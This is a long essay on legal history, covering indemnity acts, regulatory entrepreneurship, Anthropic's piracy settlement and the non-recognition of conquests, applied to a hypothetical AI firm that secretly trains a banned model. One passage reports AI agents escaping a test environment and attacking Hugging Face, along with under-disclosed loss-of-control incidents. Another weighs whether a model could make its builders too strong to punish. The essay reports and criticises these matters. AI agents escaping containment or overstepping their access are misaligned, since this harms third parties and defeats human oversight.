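When Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, Congress was not sitting. President Abraham Lincoln called it to meet on 4 July and acted alone in the meantime. He blockaded southern ports and enlarged the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. He also authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus along the route between Philadelphia and Washington. In May Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend it, but Lincoln kept the suspension in place.

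In his message to Congress on 4 July, Lincoln said he had taken the military measures, "whether strictly legal or not", because the public demanded them and they were necessary, and that he had trusted Congress to ratify them. On 6 August, Congress declared his orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers as valid as if it had authorised them in advance. This was full retroactive validation of those orders, but the statute did not mention habeas corpus.

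The owners of ships captured under the blockade challenged the seizures, but the Supreme Court upheld the blockade in 1863 by five votes to four. The majority thought Lincoln had not needed Congress's permission, and added that Congress's later ratification would have cured any defect. The four dissenters answered that Congress could not make a seizure lawful after it had happened, so with one more vote on their side, the early captures would have been ruled unlawful despite the ratification.

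Officers who had arrested civilians still faced lawsuits. In *Indemnity Act of 1863*, the historian James G. Randall calls their protection the "inevitable sequel" to the suspension of habeas corpus. In March 1863 Congress authorised the President to suspend the writ and made his orders a defence to any suit or prosecution over an arrest, search or seizure carried out under them. It also set a two-year limit for bringing such cases. An 1866 amendment extended the defence to orders from the Secretary of War and senior commanders.

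The protection had gaps, but the people arrested gained little from them. In 1864 a military commission in Indiana sentenced a civilian, Lambdin Milligan, to death. The Supreme Court freed him in 1866, holding that the army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. Milligan sued the officers responsible and won in 1871. The jury awarded him $5, partly because the two-year limit excluded much of his imprisonment.

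### The telephone companies

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept certain communications without the warrants that a 1978 statute required. AT&T and other telephone companies helped. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, and customers soon filed about 40 lawsuits. The statute allowed anyone unlawfully monitored to claim at least $1,000, so a successful suit for a million customers would have cost a company at least $1 billion.

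Congress passed a law in July 2008 to end the suits. A judge had to dismiss a case against a company if the Attorney General certified, among other possible grounds, that the company had not helped at all, or that it had helped with a programme the President had authorised to prevent terrorist attacks, after receiving written assurance that the programme was lawful. The judge could reject the certificate only if substantial evidence did not support it. A federal judge dismissed the main group of suits in 2009, and an appeals court largely upheld his decision in 2011.

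This immunity covered the companies' civil liability. Congress did not declare the surveillance lawful, and it left customers free to sue the government, though secrecy rules made those suits hard to win. A later Congress could repeal the law, but it could not easily help customers whose cases had ended, because the Supreme Court held in 1995 that Congress may not reopen final judgments in civil cases.

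One company, Qwest, had refused to take part because its lawyers doubted that the programme was legal. The companies that agreed faced no more liability than Qwest. A telephone company's lawyer would therefore have less reason to recommend refusing the next such request, provided it came in writing.

### A pardon for two FBI officials

Presidents have also protected people who broke the law on the government's behalf. In the early 1970s two senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, approved secret break-ins at the homes of people connected with the Weather Underground, a group that had planted bombs in government buildings. A jury convicted them in 1980, and the judge fined Felt $5,000 and Miller $3,500. President Ronald Reagan pardoned both in 1981, saying they had believed they had authority from the highest levels of government.

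Reagan risked little by pardoning two men who had served the government for decades and posed no threat to it. South Korea's president pardoned Chun and Roh to calm a divided country. An AI company could hope for a pardon on either ground, but it would struggle to claim that it had served the government if no official had asked it to do anything.

### TikTok and the promise not to sue

In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok, by 19 January 2025. Otherwise, companies that distributed or hosted the app in the United States would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok said it had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. ByteDance did not sell, and on 20 January President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce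 the law for 75 days. He later extended the pause several times.

Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February, after Attorney General Pamela Bondi had written to them, rather than rely on the President's order alone. She gave stronger assurances in the letters of 5 April collected in the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). She told Apple that it had "committed no violation of the Act" and had incurred no liability. She also told Apple and Google that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period. In letters of the same date, she told Akamai, Amazon, Digital Realty, Fastly, Microsoft and T-Mobile that they had committed no violation, but she did not relinquish claims against them.

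Waiting 75 days to sue is ordinary prosecutorial discretion, but Bondi went well beyond that by stating that no violation had occurred. She based this on her view that the law must not interfere with the President's powers over national security and foreign affairs. The legal publication Lawfare called her claims "astonishing in their breadth". If she was wrong, her letters could not make the companies' conduct lawful, since only Congress can change a statute. In 1689, England's Parliament denied its kings the power to set statutes aside.

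Her surrender of the government's claims is harder to assess. She based it on the Attorney General's control over litigation and power to make settlements that bind later officials. But each party to a settlement usually gives something up, and Apple's letter mentions no payment or promise by Apple. Techdirt's *Don't Worry About That Pesky Law Congress Passed* suggests she may have added the word "irrevocably" because the companies feared a later Attorney General would prosecute them.

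They had some reason to worry. Federal law generally allows five years to sue for a civil penalty, so the government could sue over conduct in January 2025 as late as January 2030, a year after the next president takes office. The companies would reply that it was unfair to punish them for relying on the Attorney General's reading of the law, and American courts sometimes accept that defence. A later government also has less reason to sue because a mostly American-owned joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026.

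### Should an official break the law and then confess?

The law professor Oren Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), argues that a legal system may need some illegal acts in an emergency, and should deal with them openly. His model works roughly as follows:

1. An official faces a grave emergency and believes that only an illegal act will protect the public.
2. She acts, knowing that the law forbids it and that she may be punished.
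3. She publicly admits what she did and explains why.
4. The public decides whether to ratify the act or hold her responsible. It may do this through a legislature, a jury or an election.

Gross wants to avoid changing the law to fit the emergency. If a court rules that the constitution permits detention without trial in wartime, later governments can cite the ruling in less serious situations. If the detention remains illegal and the legislature forgives the official, the prohibition still applies in later cases. Lincoln's conduct comes close to this model, since he acted openly and then went to Congress, although he argued that much of what he had done was lawful.

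One objection is that officials will come to expect forgiveness. A president who knows that Congress ratified Lincoln's orders and protected the telephone companies may treat ratification as a formality. The public may also be a poor judge soon after an attack, when it is frightened and the people the government harmed belong to an unpopular minority. Wright was lucky that a jury heard his case before the Irish Parliament passed its broader act.

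Gross replies that officials who act illegally can't be sure their acts will be ratified later, which makes breaking the law riskier. They will take the risk only if they think the danger is serious enough to persuade others afterward. This argument is persuasive where legislatures do refuse. If Congress rejected about 40% of petitions, an officer who thought his chances were average would expect to bear about $3,400 of a bill the size of Little's, and might have to pay all of it. But if Keith was right that colonies "invariably adopted" indemnity acts, their officials were uncertain only about how the acts would be worded.

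The government removed much of that uncertainty for the TikTok companies. It gave them assurances while the conduct was still going on, and it promised never to sue the two with the most prominent app stores. The telephone companies faced more risk, but they did not confess. A newspaper exposed the programme. Neither case fits Gross's model, and the restraint he describes would be weaker in both.

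### Would a secret AI project qualify?

The people whom American governments forgave in these cases had more in common than their success.

| Forgiven | Whose authority they had | Public at the time? | Danger or reason given | What forgiveness removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain Little, 1807 | The President's | Yes | Naval conflict with France | The cost of the damages |
| Lincoln, 1861 | His own as President | Yes | Civil war | Any illegality in his military orders |
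| Union officers, 1863 | The President's | Mostly | Civil war | Suits and prosecutions |
| Felt and Miller, 1981 | Their superiors', they believed | No | Bombings | The criminal convictions |
| Telephone companies, 2008 | The President's | No | Terrorism | Customers' lawsuits |
| TikTok's suppliers, 2025 | The President's | Yes | Foreign policy and national security | Federal penalties, perhaps only for a time |

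The lawbreakers had state backing in every row, but they did not always act openly. The FBI officials and the telephone companies hid what they did from the public, while people inside the government knew and approved. Those people had reasons to protect them afterwards. A trial of the telephone companies would also have exposed the officials who asked for their help, and companies that had to pay damages might have refused to help next time.

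The table leaves out everyone governments refused to forgive, but it suggests what the company in the opening example lacks. Its directors misled the regulator, so no official shares the blame for the project or has promised them anything. They would have to rely on the value of what they had built, as some companies have relied on their popularity with customers.

The directors could still claim an emergency, saying that a foreign rival was about to finish a similar model and that the government would have taken too long to approve theirs. This would be easier to believe if they had asked for approval. Lincoln summoned Congress within days of the attack on Fort Sumter, whereas a company that spends months renting computing power through subsidiaries has plenty of time to approach somebody in government. The need for secrecy might explain why it avoided a public hearing, but it could still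 have told the regulator the truth in private.

The directors' position would change if an intelligence agency had asked for the model and assured them in writing that the project was lawful. They would then resemble the telephone companies, and Congress might well protect them from lawsuits. In court, the agency's backing could help them more than a better model would. But the directors are mainly worried about prison, and the 2008 law gave the telephone companies no immunity from criminal charges.

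Without a sponsor, the directors could finish the model, announce what they had done and ask the public to ratify it, as Gross's official would. This would count as ratification in Gross's sense only if the public could refuse and punish them. If the model had already made the company too strong to punish, a favourable vote would show little more than the obedience from fear that Justice Haynes refused to count in Grenada. The directors would face a real vote, which they could lose, only if the company were still weak enough to punish.

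## Have companies escaped the rules by growing too valuable to punish?

Some companies have won a vote of this kind by becoming popular first. They start operating when they are breaking a rule or when it is unclear whether the rule applies. By the time officials respond, enforcing the rule means taking away something voters use every day.

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, by the law professors Pollman and Barry (2017), uses its title as the name for the strategy of building a business whose plan depends heavily on changing the law. Its examples include Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy-sports company DraftKings. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, some of these companies enter a market quickly and try to become too big to ban before regulators can respond. If regulators do act, the companies mobilise their users against them.

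The strategy doesn't require secrecy or even a clear offence. Pollman and Barry note that when Tesla went public, it planned to sell cars directly to customers, which meant fighting state laws that restricted such sales. Anyone who bought its shares could read about this legal problem.

### Uber becomes legal

Uber, then called UberCab, began taking bookings in San Francisco in 2010. On 20 October the city's transport agency and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses hired cars, ordered it to stop because it had no licence. They threatened jail and fines of up to $5,000 for each violation. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating.

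In 2012 two of Uber's rivals, Lyft and SideCar, began matching passengers with ordinary people driving their own cars. That November the Commission fined all three companies $20,000 each. Two months later it suspended Uber's fine and let the company operate while it wrote new rules. In April 2013 Uber announced that it would use ordinary drivers too, wherever regulators had tacitly approved the practice by leaving its competitors alone. On 19 September 2013, just under three years after Uber was ordered to stop, the Commission made such companies legal by creating a new category for them, which required background checks for drivers and insurance of $1 million per incident.

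The Commission accepted the result and set conditions for the future. This did not retroactively validate Uber's earlier operations, because the Commission did not declare that Uber had held a licence since 2010.

When New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on ride-hailing cars in July 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed users long waits or no cars and invited them to complain to the city. The mayor dropped the plan within days. But the city passed a cap in 2018, even though Uber was larger and had more users. By then traffic had worsened and several taxi drivers had killed themselves, so Uber's popularity with passengers was no longer enough to prevent a cap.

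French authorities were less patient with Uber, which launched a service there with unlicensed drivers in 2014 and kept it going after a new law prohibited it. In June 2015 the police detained two of the company's senior managers, and Uber suspended the service within a week. A year later a Paris court fined the company €800,000 and the managers €30,000 and €20,000, suspending half of each fine. The fines were small, but the threat to individuals had already stopped the service, something regulators elsewhere had failed to do in years of arguments with the company.

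Uber has also paid larger sums since becoming legal in California.

| Year | Paid to | Amount | Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | California Public Utilities Commission | $7.6 million | Trip data it failed to hand over |
| 2016 | San Francisco and Los Angeles prosecutors | Up to $25 million | Claims about driver background checks |
| 2017 | Federal Trade Commission | $20 million | Exaggerated claims about drivers' earnings |
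| 2018 | All 50 states and Washington, DC | $148 million | A data breach it had concealed |
| 2022 | New Jersey | $100 million | Unpaid contributions to workers' benefit funds |
| 2023 | New York, for drivers | $290 million | Taxes and fees deducted from drivers' pay |
| 2024 | Australian taxi and hire-car operators | A$272 million (about US$178 million) | Losses from its unlawful entry into their market |

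These payments total about $770 million, a little under 1% of Uber's roughly $82 billion valuation when it went public in 2019. The list is incomplete, but even a total several times larger would not have made the company regret entering the market.

Only the Australian settlement concerned operating without a licence, and most of the money was for other things. Uber settled with taxi operators who had sued over its early years in Australia, even though the states there had since legalised its service. California sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 for classing drivers as independent contractors instead of employees. Together with other app companies, they spent more than $200 million on a ballot measure that let them continue, and about 59% of voters approved it that November. The measure settled the drivers' status from then on, but California likewise kept suing over the earlier period.

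Concealment proved riskier than operating without a licence. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding the data breach. He received three years' probation. The company in the opening example also plans to mislead its regulator, so its directors could face a similar charge whatever happens to the ban on their model.

### Napster and Aereo had users too

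Napster, launched in June 1999, let people copy music files from one another's computers for free. Record companies sued that December. A federal judge ordered Napster to stop the trade in their music in July 2000, and an appeals court largely agreed in February 2001. More than 26 million people used the service that month. Napster shut down its file-sharing in July 2001 and went bankrupt in 2002. The German media company Bertelsmann, which had lent it money, later paid $60 million to settle a claim by Universal Music.

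Aereo was much smaller and more careful about the law. From March 2012 it rented each subscriber a tiny antenna, which picked up broadcast television and sent it over the internet. Because each customer had a separate antenna and copy, Aereo argued that it was only supplying equipment and needed no permission from broadcasters. Two lower courts refused to stop it. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three, reasoning that it operated much like a cable company. Aereo suspended its service three days later and asked its customers to lobby Congress. It had reported fewer than 80,000 subscribers at the end of 2013, and Congress did not rescue it. It filed for bankruptcy that November and later settled with the broadcasters for $950,000.

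Napster had far more users in 2001 than Uber had when California legalised it, so a lack of users may not be why Aereo failed. Both Napster and Aereo faced opponents who owned rights under federal copyright law. A record company can sue without a mayor's help, and one federal court order can stop a service across the country. Only Congress could have changed the law to save Napster, while Uber could look for a friendly city or state and use it as an example to others.

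Uber's business was also easier than Napster's to reconcile with the purpose of the rules. Regulators wanted safe drivers and insured cars, and they could demand both from Uber. Record companies wanted people to pay for music, and Napster attracted users by letting them get it for free. The industry did eventually accept digital distribution, and Apple opened a licensed online music store in 2003, but that was too late to benefit Napster, which had shown how many people wanted to get music online.

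Some companies that broke the law failed even where the law changed. SideCar helped force the change in California but closed at the end of 2015. Napster, Aereo and SideCar are still remembered, but many lesser-known companies must have stopped after the first official letter. Uber's record is therefore weak evidence of the odds facing a company that is about to try the same thing.

### Seven million pirated books

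AI developers have faced a similar test over their training material. Anthropic wanted large numbers of books for its Claude models. In early 2021 one of its founders downloaded a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. The company took at least five million more copies from a pirate library that June and at least two million from another in July 2022. It could have bought many of them, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

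Three authors sued in August 2024. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup considered whether Anthropic had made fair use of their books. Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on its market. On 23 June 2025 Alsup reached different results for three kinds of copying:

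- Copying books to train the models was fair use. It served a very different purpose from selling books to readers, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic replaced each paper copy with a digital one and did not pass it on.
- Downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept the copies even after deciding that it would not train on them.

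Anthropic argued that the downloads were a step towards a lawful and valuable use. Judge Alsup thought AI training was among the most transformative technologies that many people would see in their lifetimes, but he rejected the idea that "an exciting end product" excused every step that led to it. He also held that buying a book later would not "absolve" the company of stealing it, though it might reduce the damages.

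The judge held that the law had allowed the training itself all along, so there was no offence for Anthropic's success to excuse. A useful product may have helped Anthropic make this argument, since he could see that Claude did something different from a book, but it could not help with copies that sat unused in a library.

Anthropic now faced a trial on damages. American law allows between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The case came to cover about 482,000 books, far fewer than the seven million downloads, partly because some were duplicates and many lacked the necessary copyright registration. Damages could therefore have run from about $360 million to $72 billion. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy its models.

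A different judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, rejecting objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 a book and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The authors' lawyer called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery in history.

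### Did Anthropic pay a price or a penalty?

The settlement released Anthropic from the authors' claims over past conduct, but it did not legalise the downloads or license Anthropic to make more. It also did not cover claims about what Anthropic's models produce. In the toll bridge analogy, Anthropic kept the bridge and paid for the unlawful building work.

Whether the payment would deter another company depends on what it is compared with. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in the month of the settlement, so it gave up less than 1% of its value. If pirated books were essential to reaching that valuation, they were a bargain. But Anthropic could have bought new copies of 482,000 books at $20 each for under $10 million, and it paid about 150 times as much. Piracy didn't save the company money on books, but it may have saved time, because the company began buying and scanning books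 on a large scale about three years after its first downloads.

The secret AI project is different because a developer subject to a total ban cannot obtain its model lawfully by paying more. It will therefore compare the penalty only with what it expects to gain. A fine that would easily deter the theft of books might not deter the training run at all.

The law on training remains unsettled. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same district, decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, and Chhabria considered those downloads in light of their eventual use for training. That comes closer than Alsup's ruling to excusing the downloads because of their purpose. But Chhabria said that Meta had won because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, and that training without permission would often be illegal if it flooded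 the market with competing works. He did not accept that a ruling against the companies would stop the technology, because if they needed the books and expected to earn billions from them, they would find a way to pay.

In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them. The same month the High Court in London largely rejected a claim by the photo agency Getty Images, holding that an image model that does not store copies of pictures is not itself an infringing copy. Both decisions depended on what the models contained, and neither court treated the models' usefulness as a defence. Reuters described the authors' case against Anthropic as one of dozens, so a developer still cannot be sure which copying it will have to pay for.

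### California sues OpenAI

More serious accusations reached the courts in November 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

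California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also accuses the company of assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state says OpenAI then obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with material it had already published.

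The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a community shares. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of two OpenAI entities to pay $2,500 for every violation of the competition law.

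The total would depend on what a court counts as a violation. The two entities would owe $400,000 together if it counted each of 80 incidents once, but could owe $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled Californians. The court orders may matter more than either figure, since a company cannot simply pay to ignore them.

OpenAI first defended itself in public by saying that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, that may justify a general rule, but it does not answer the accusation that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

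Bonta was still publicising the suit on 22 November, when he wrote that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case is at its first stage, and the state has yet to prove its allegations. Because it is a civil case, nobody can go to prison as a result.

### Asking a judge to stop development

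Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups asked the same San Francisco court for a much broader order, one that would stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

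The advocacy groups suing AI companies quote the companies' own leaders. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has warned of "civilization destruction". These remarks make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't show that a particular training run breaks a particular law.

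The main difficulty for the groups suing is that California's AI statute regulates advanced models without banning them, and they are asking a judge to use general business law to impose a ban that legislators have only proposed. They must also show that they themselves have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. On 13 November, the day after the suit was filed, the companies had not filed a response and no court had ruled. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately reply.

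Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harm to users. The Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls it the first such suit by a state. In September, Florida asked the judge to forbid OpenAI to develop new models without outside oversight. The judge had not decided by mid-November, according to Claims Journal. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight more states sued in October, seeking penalties and limits on self-improving models.

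These suits test whether officials will act against a company that many voters use and that the federal government wants to succeed. They do not test Uber's strategy directly, because OpenAI did not plan the attack on Hugging Face as a way into a market. Several states have been willing to try. Claims Journal reports that the Trump administration has avoided broad regulation for fear of losing ground to China. The industry's value to the government has so far helped keep new federal rules away, but it has not exempted anyone from the general laws the states rely on.

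### Time is what they gained

Uber was popular enough to get the law changed for the future, but it still had to answer for some of its past conduct. Anthropic kept its models but paid heavily for the books. Neither company persuaded an authority that its later success made its earlier breach lawful. Napster shut down despite having millions of users.

But all of them gained time. Napster and Aereo each ran for about two years before the courts stopped them. More than four years passed between Anthropic's first pirated download and Alsup's ruling. For an ordinary business, a delay is worth only what the business can earn before it is penalized. The directors of the secret AI project might need only the delay, if they are right that no one could hold them to account once the model was finished.

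But they could not use Uber's method to gain that time. Uber's customers could defend it because they knew about it and wanted to keep using it. A secret model has no customers to lobby a mayor, so only secrecy protects the project until the model is finished. If an employee reports the project halfway through, the directors will have an unfinished model and a record of lies to the regulator. They could build public support by releasing earlier versions, but a regulator could test those versions too.

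## Do other states accept a rule-breaker who has succeeded?

No regulator would act against a government that signed a treaty against very capable AI models and then secretly trained one. International law has no police, and a state can usually stay out of international courts by not accepting their jurisdiction. So other governments would each have to decide whether to punish the rule-breaker, trade with it, or treat its new position as settled. Governments have made such decisions many times about seized territory and a few times about nuclear weapons.

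### Two maxims

International lawyers cite two opposing Latin maxims. *Ex injuria jus non oritur* means that no right arises from a wrong, so a government whose army illegally seizes a province does not gain title to it. *Ex factis jus oritur* means that law arises from facts. Many present borders began as conquests, and a legal system that ignored who actually governs a place would be of little use to anyone dealing with that place.

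The first maxim is hard to uphold where enforcement is weak. Dawidowicz writes in *The Obligation of Non-Recognition of an Unlawful Situation* that an unlawful situation may be "cured" over time if the injured state waives its claim or other states acquiesce for long enough. He quotes the British lawyer Ian Brownlie, who thought this would happen only rarely, after very long possession or general acquiescence.

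*Critical Remarks on Lauterpacht's Recognition in International Law* (Kunz, 1950) argues that failed secession or civil war is treason, but "successful secession or civil war creates new law". This resembles *Dosso*, but Kunz had a reason that applies only between states. A coup breaks a national constitution, which international law generally does not enforce. A state that invades its neighbour or breaks a treaty, however, violates international law. Kunz thought effectiveness should count there too, but a government cannot establish that just by pointing out how readily its neighbours accept coups.

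### What recognition does

Recognising a state means accepting that it exists as a member of the international community, while recognising a government means accepting that a particular group may speak for a state. After a coup, usually only recognition of the government is in doubt.

Lawyers disagree about whether recognition creates a state or only acknowledges one. Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*, defends the second view, because if recognition created states, the same country would exist for some of its neighbours and not for others. Lauterpacht (1944), in *Recognition of States in International Law*, argued that governments have a duty to recognise any community that meets the legal conditions for statehood, because no international body can decide the matter for them. Crawford replies that a public act of recognition is political and optional, although a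 government that withholds it must still respect the other state's basic rights.

A Costa Rican case shows how little recognition by other states may matter. Federico Tinoco seized power there in 1917 and ruled for thirty months. Britain never recognised his government but later brought claims based on contracts he had made. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Taft, held in 1923 that Tinoco's government had been the government of Costa Rica because it had controlled the country. He gave less weight to other states' refusals to recognise it because they were based on how Tinoco took power rather than on whether he held it. Britain still lost most of its claims, for other reasons.

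In 1980 Britain stopped formally recognising governments, partly because people mistook recognition for approval. It said its dealings with a new regime would depend on whether the regime controlled the country and seemed likely to keep control. Governments can also demand something in return for recognition. The United States did not recognise the Soviet Union until 1933, after obtaining promises about unpaid debts and interference in American affairs.

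Recognition can even apply retroactively in a national court. After Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936, Ethiopia's exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, sued in England for money that a telegraph company owed his country. He won at first, because Britain still regarded him as the lawful sovereign. Before the appeal, Britain recognised Italy as the lawful sovereign. The Court of Appeal backdated that recognition to when Britain had first accepted Italy's control, and the money went to the King of Italy. Crawford says that international law has no general rule that recognition is retroactive. In 1941, after British and Ethiopian forces had driven the Italians out, Britain treated its recognition of Italian sovereignty as void.

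### Refusing to recognise a conquest

Japan seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931. The following January the American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise any change brought about by breaking the Pact of Paris, a 1928 treaty against war. The members of the League of Nations adopted the same policy, now called the Stimson doctrine, in March 1932. Japan nevertheless kept its puppet state in Manchuria until the Soviet army invaded in 1945.

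A refusal to recognise an annexation can matter long afterwards. The United States never accepted the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. When the three countries broke away in 1991, many governments treated them as old states resuming their independence. Moscow had held them for most of the intervening 51 years, but those governments did not think this had made the annexation legitimate.

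The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later wrote the principle down as a duty. States must not recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, or help to maintain it. A peremptory norm is a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside, such as the ban on aggression. Dawidowicz finds the duty well established for territory taken by force and for apartheid, but thinks its exact content is unclear. He also argues that it applies only where the wrongdoer claims some legal status or right, since otherwise there is nothing for other states to refuse to recognise.

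Rhodesia's government declared independence in 1965, and the next day the UN Security Council called on all states not to recognise it. The Council later imposed sanctions and told states to reject the regime's passports. Rhodesia's own judges accepted the regime in 1968, under a doctrine that Kumar (2016), in *International Law, Kelsen and the Aberrant Revolution*, calls revolutionary legality. No foreign government ever formally recognised the regime, though South Africa and Portugal traded with it. From 1972 to 1977 American law also allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome, which industry and the military wanted. A long guerrilla war and South African pressure weakened the regime, and in December 1979 it handed power back to a British governor. Zimbabwe became independent in April 1980, which closed the question of status. Ian Smith, who had led the rebellion, never stood trial for it and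 sat in Zimbabwe's parliament until 1987.

**Northern Cyprus.** Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 after a coup there and occupied the north, which declared independence as the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus on 15 November 1983. Three days later the UN Security Council called the declaration legally invalid. More than 43 years later, only Turkey recognises the republic, but the republic's government still runs the north.

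Most governments still regard Crimea as part of Ukraine, although Russia seized it in early 2014 and annexed it that March. The UN General Assembly rejected the annexation by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. In 2018 the United States promised to keep refusing recognition, as it had with the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. But in April 2025 the American envoy Steve Witkoff circulated peace terms that offered legal recognition of Russian control, according to a pseudonymous blog post, Beefeater Fella's *A Concise History of Twenty Peace Offers by Ukraine* (2026). The war that Russia widened in 2022 was still going on in November 2026, when American envoys were warning both sides that the current talks might be the last realistic chance of a deal (Zadorozhnyy, *Trump's envoys warn Russia that time is running out*, 2026).

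The American offer shows that a government may trade away a refusal it once called a matter of principle. Australia did so to gain access to oil. It recognised Indonesia's annexation of East Timor in 1979 and then signed a treaty with Indonesia to share the oil under the sea between them. When East Timor became independent in 2002, the treaty had to be replaced.

### Births, divorces and airline permits

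A strict refusal to recognise a rule-breaker's acts would mostly hurt people who had no part in the seizure. South Africa went on governing neighbouring Namibia after the UN ended its right to do so in 1966. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that South Africa's official acts there were invalid, but made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, which other states could not ignore without harming the inhabitants. Ukrainian law makes a similar exception for documents that prove a birth or death in occupied Crimea.

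English judges have made a similar distinction for Northern Cyprus. In *Emin v Yeldag* (2002) a judge accepted a divorce granted there, because accepting it did not undermine British foreign policy. But another judge upheld the government's refusal to let an airline fly directly between Britain and the north, reasoning that aviation was a public and international matter and that the recognised government in the south had the right to control the island's air traffic. The European Court of Justice likewise refused in 1994 to let exporters rely on certificates of origin issued by northern officials.

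The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Cyprus v Turkey* (2001), where it observed that "life goes on in the territory concerned for its inhabitants" and held that courts could not simply ignore the local authorities. In *Demopoulos v Turkey* (2010), it required Greek Cypriots who had lost property in northern Cyprus to seek a remedy there, from a body set up under the laws of a state their own government does not recognise, before applying to the Court.

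These exceptions work much like the necessity doctrine, but they help the regime as well as the inhabitants. Each accepted divorce or property award makes the regime a little easier to live under. After several decades, the difference between tolerating its officials and accepting them may matter mainly to diplomats and exporters.

### How often does a land grab work?

The political scientist Dan Altman defines a territorial fait accompli as a state taking land unilaterally, without first publicly threatening force to make the owner give it up. *States Win Territory by Fait Accompli, Not Coercive Threats*, a summary of his 2017 article, gives 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which public threats led to a handover of territory.

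The ratio of almost nine to one shows how states have gained land, but not how likely a seizure is to succeed, which would require counting the failures on each side of the ratio. The count of 112 seizures also doesn't show how many gains lasted. Argentina held the Falkland Islands for 74 days in 1982 and Iraq held Kuwait for about seven months, while Russia has held Crimea for more than twelve years. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, covers a broader set of 175 attempted conquests from 1918 to 2024 and finds that many wars since 1945 began when a state misjudged what it could get away with.

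The choice of targets is more instructive for an AI project. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then occupied large areas. Altman (2020) found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that they have since more often seized small places and tried to avoid war. They increasingly pick land with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the owner has less reason to fight. Because such seizures have not declined, he concludes that the danger of war restrains states more than any rule against moving borders does.

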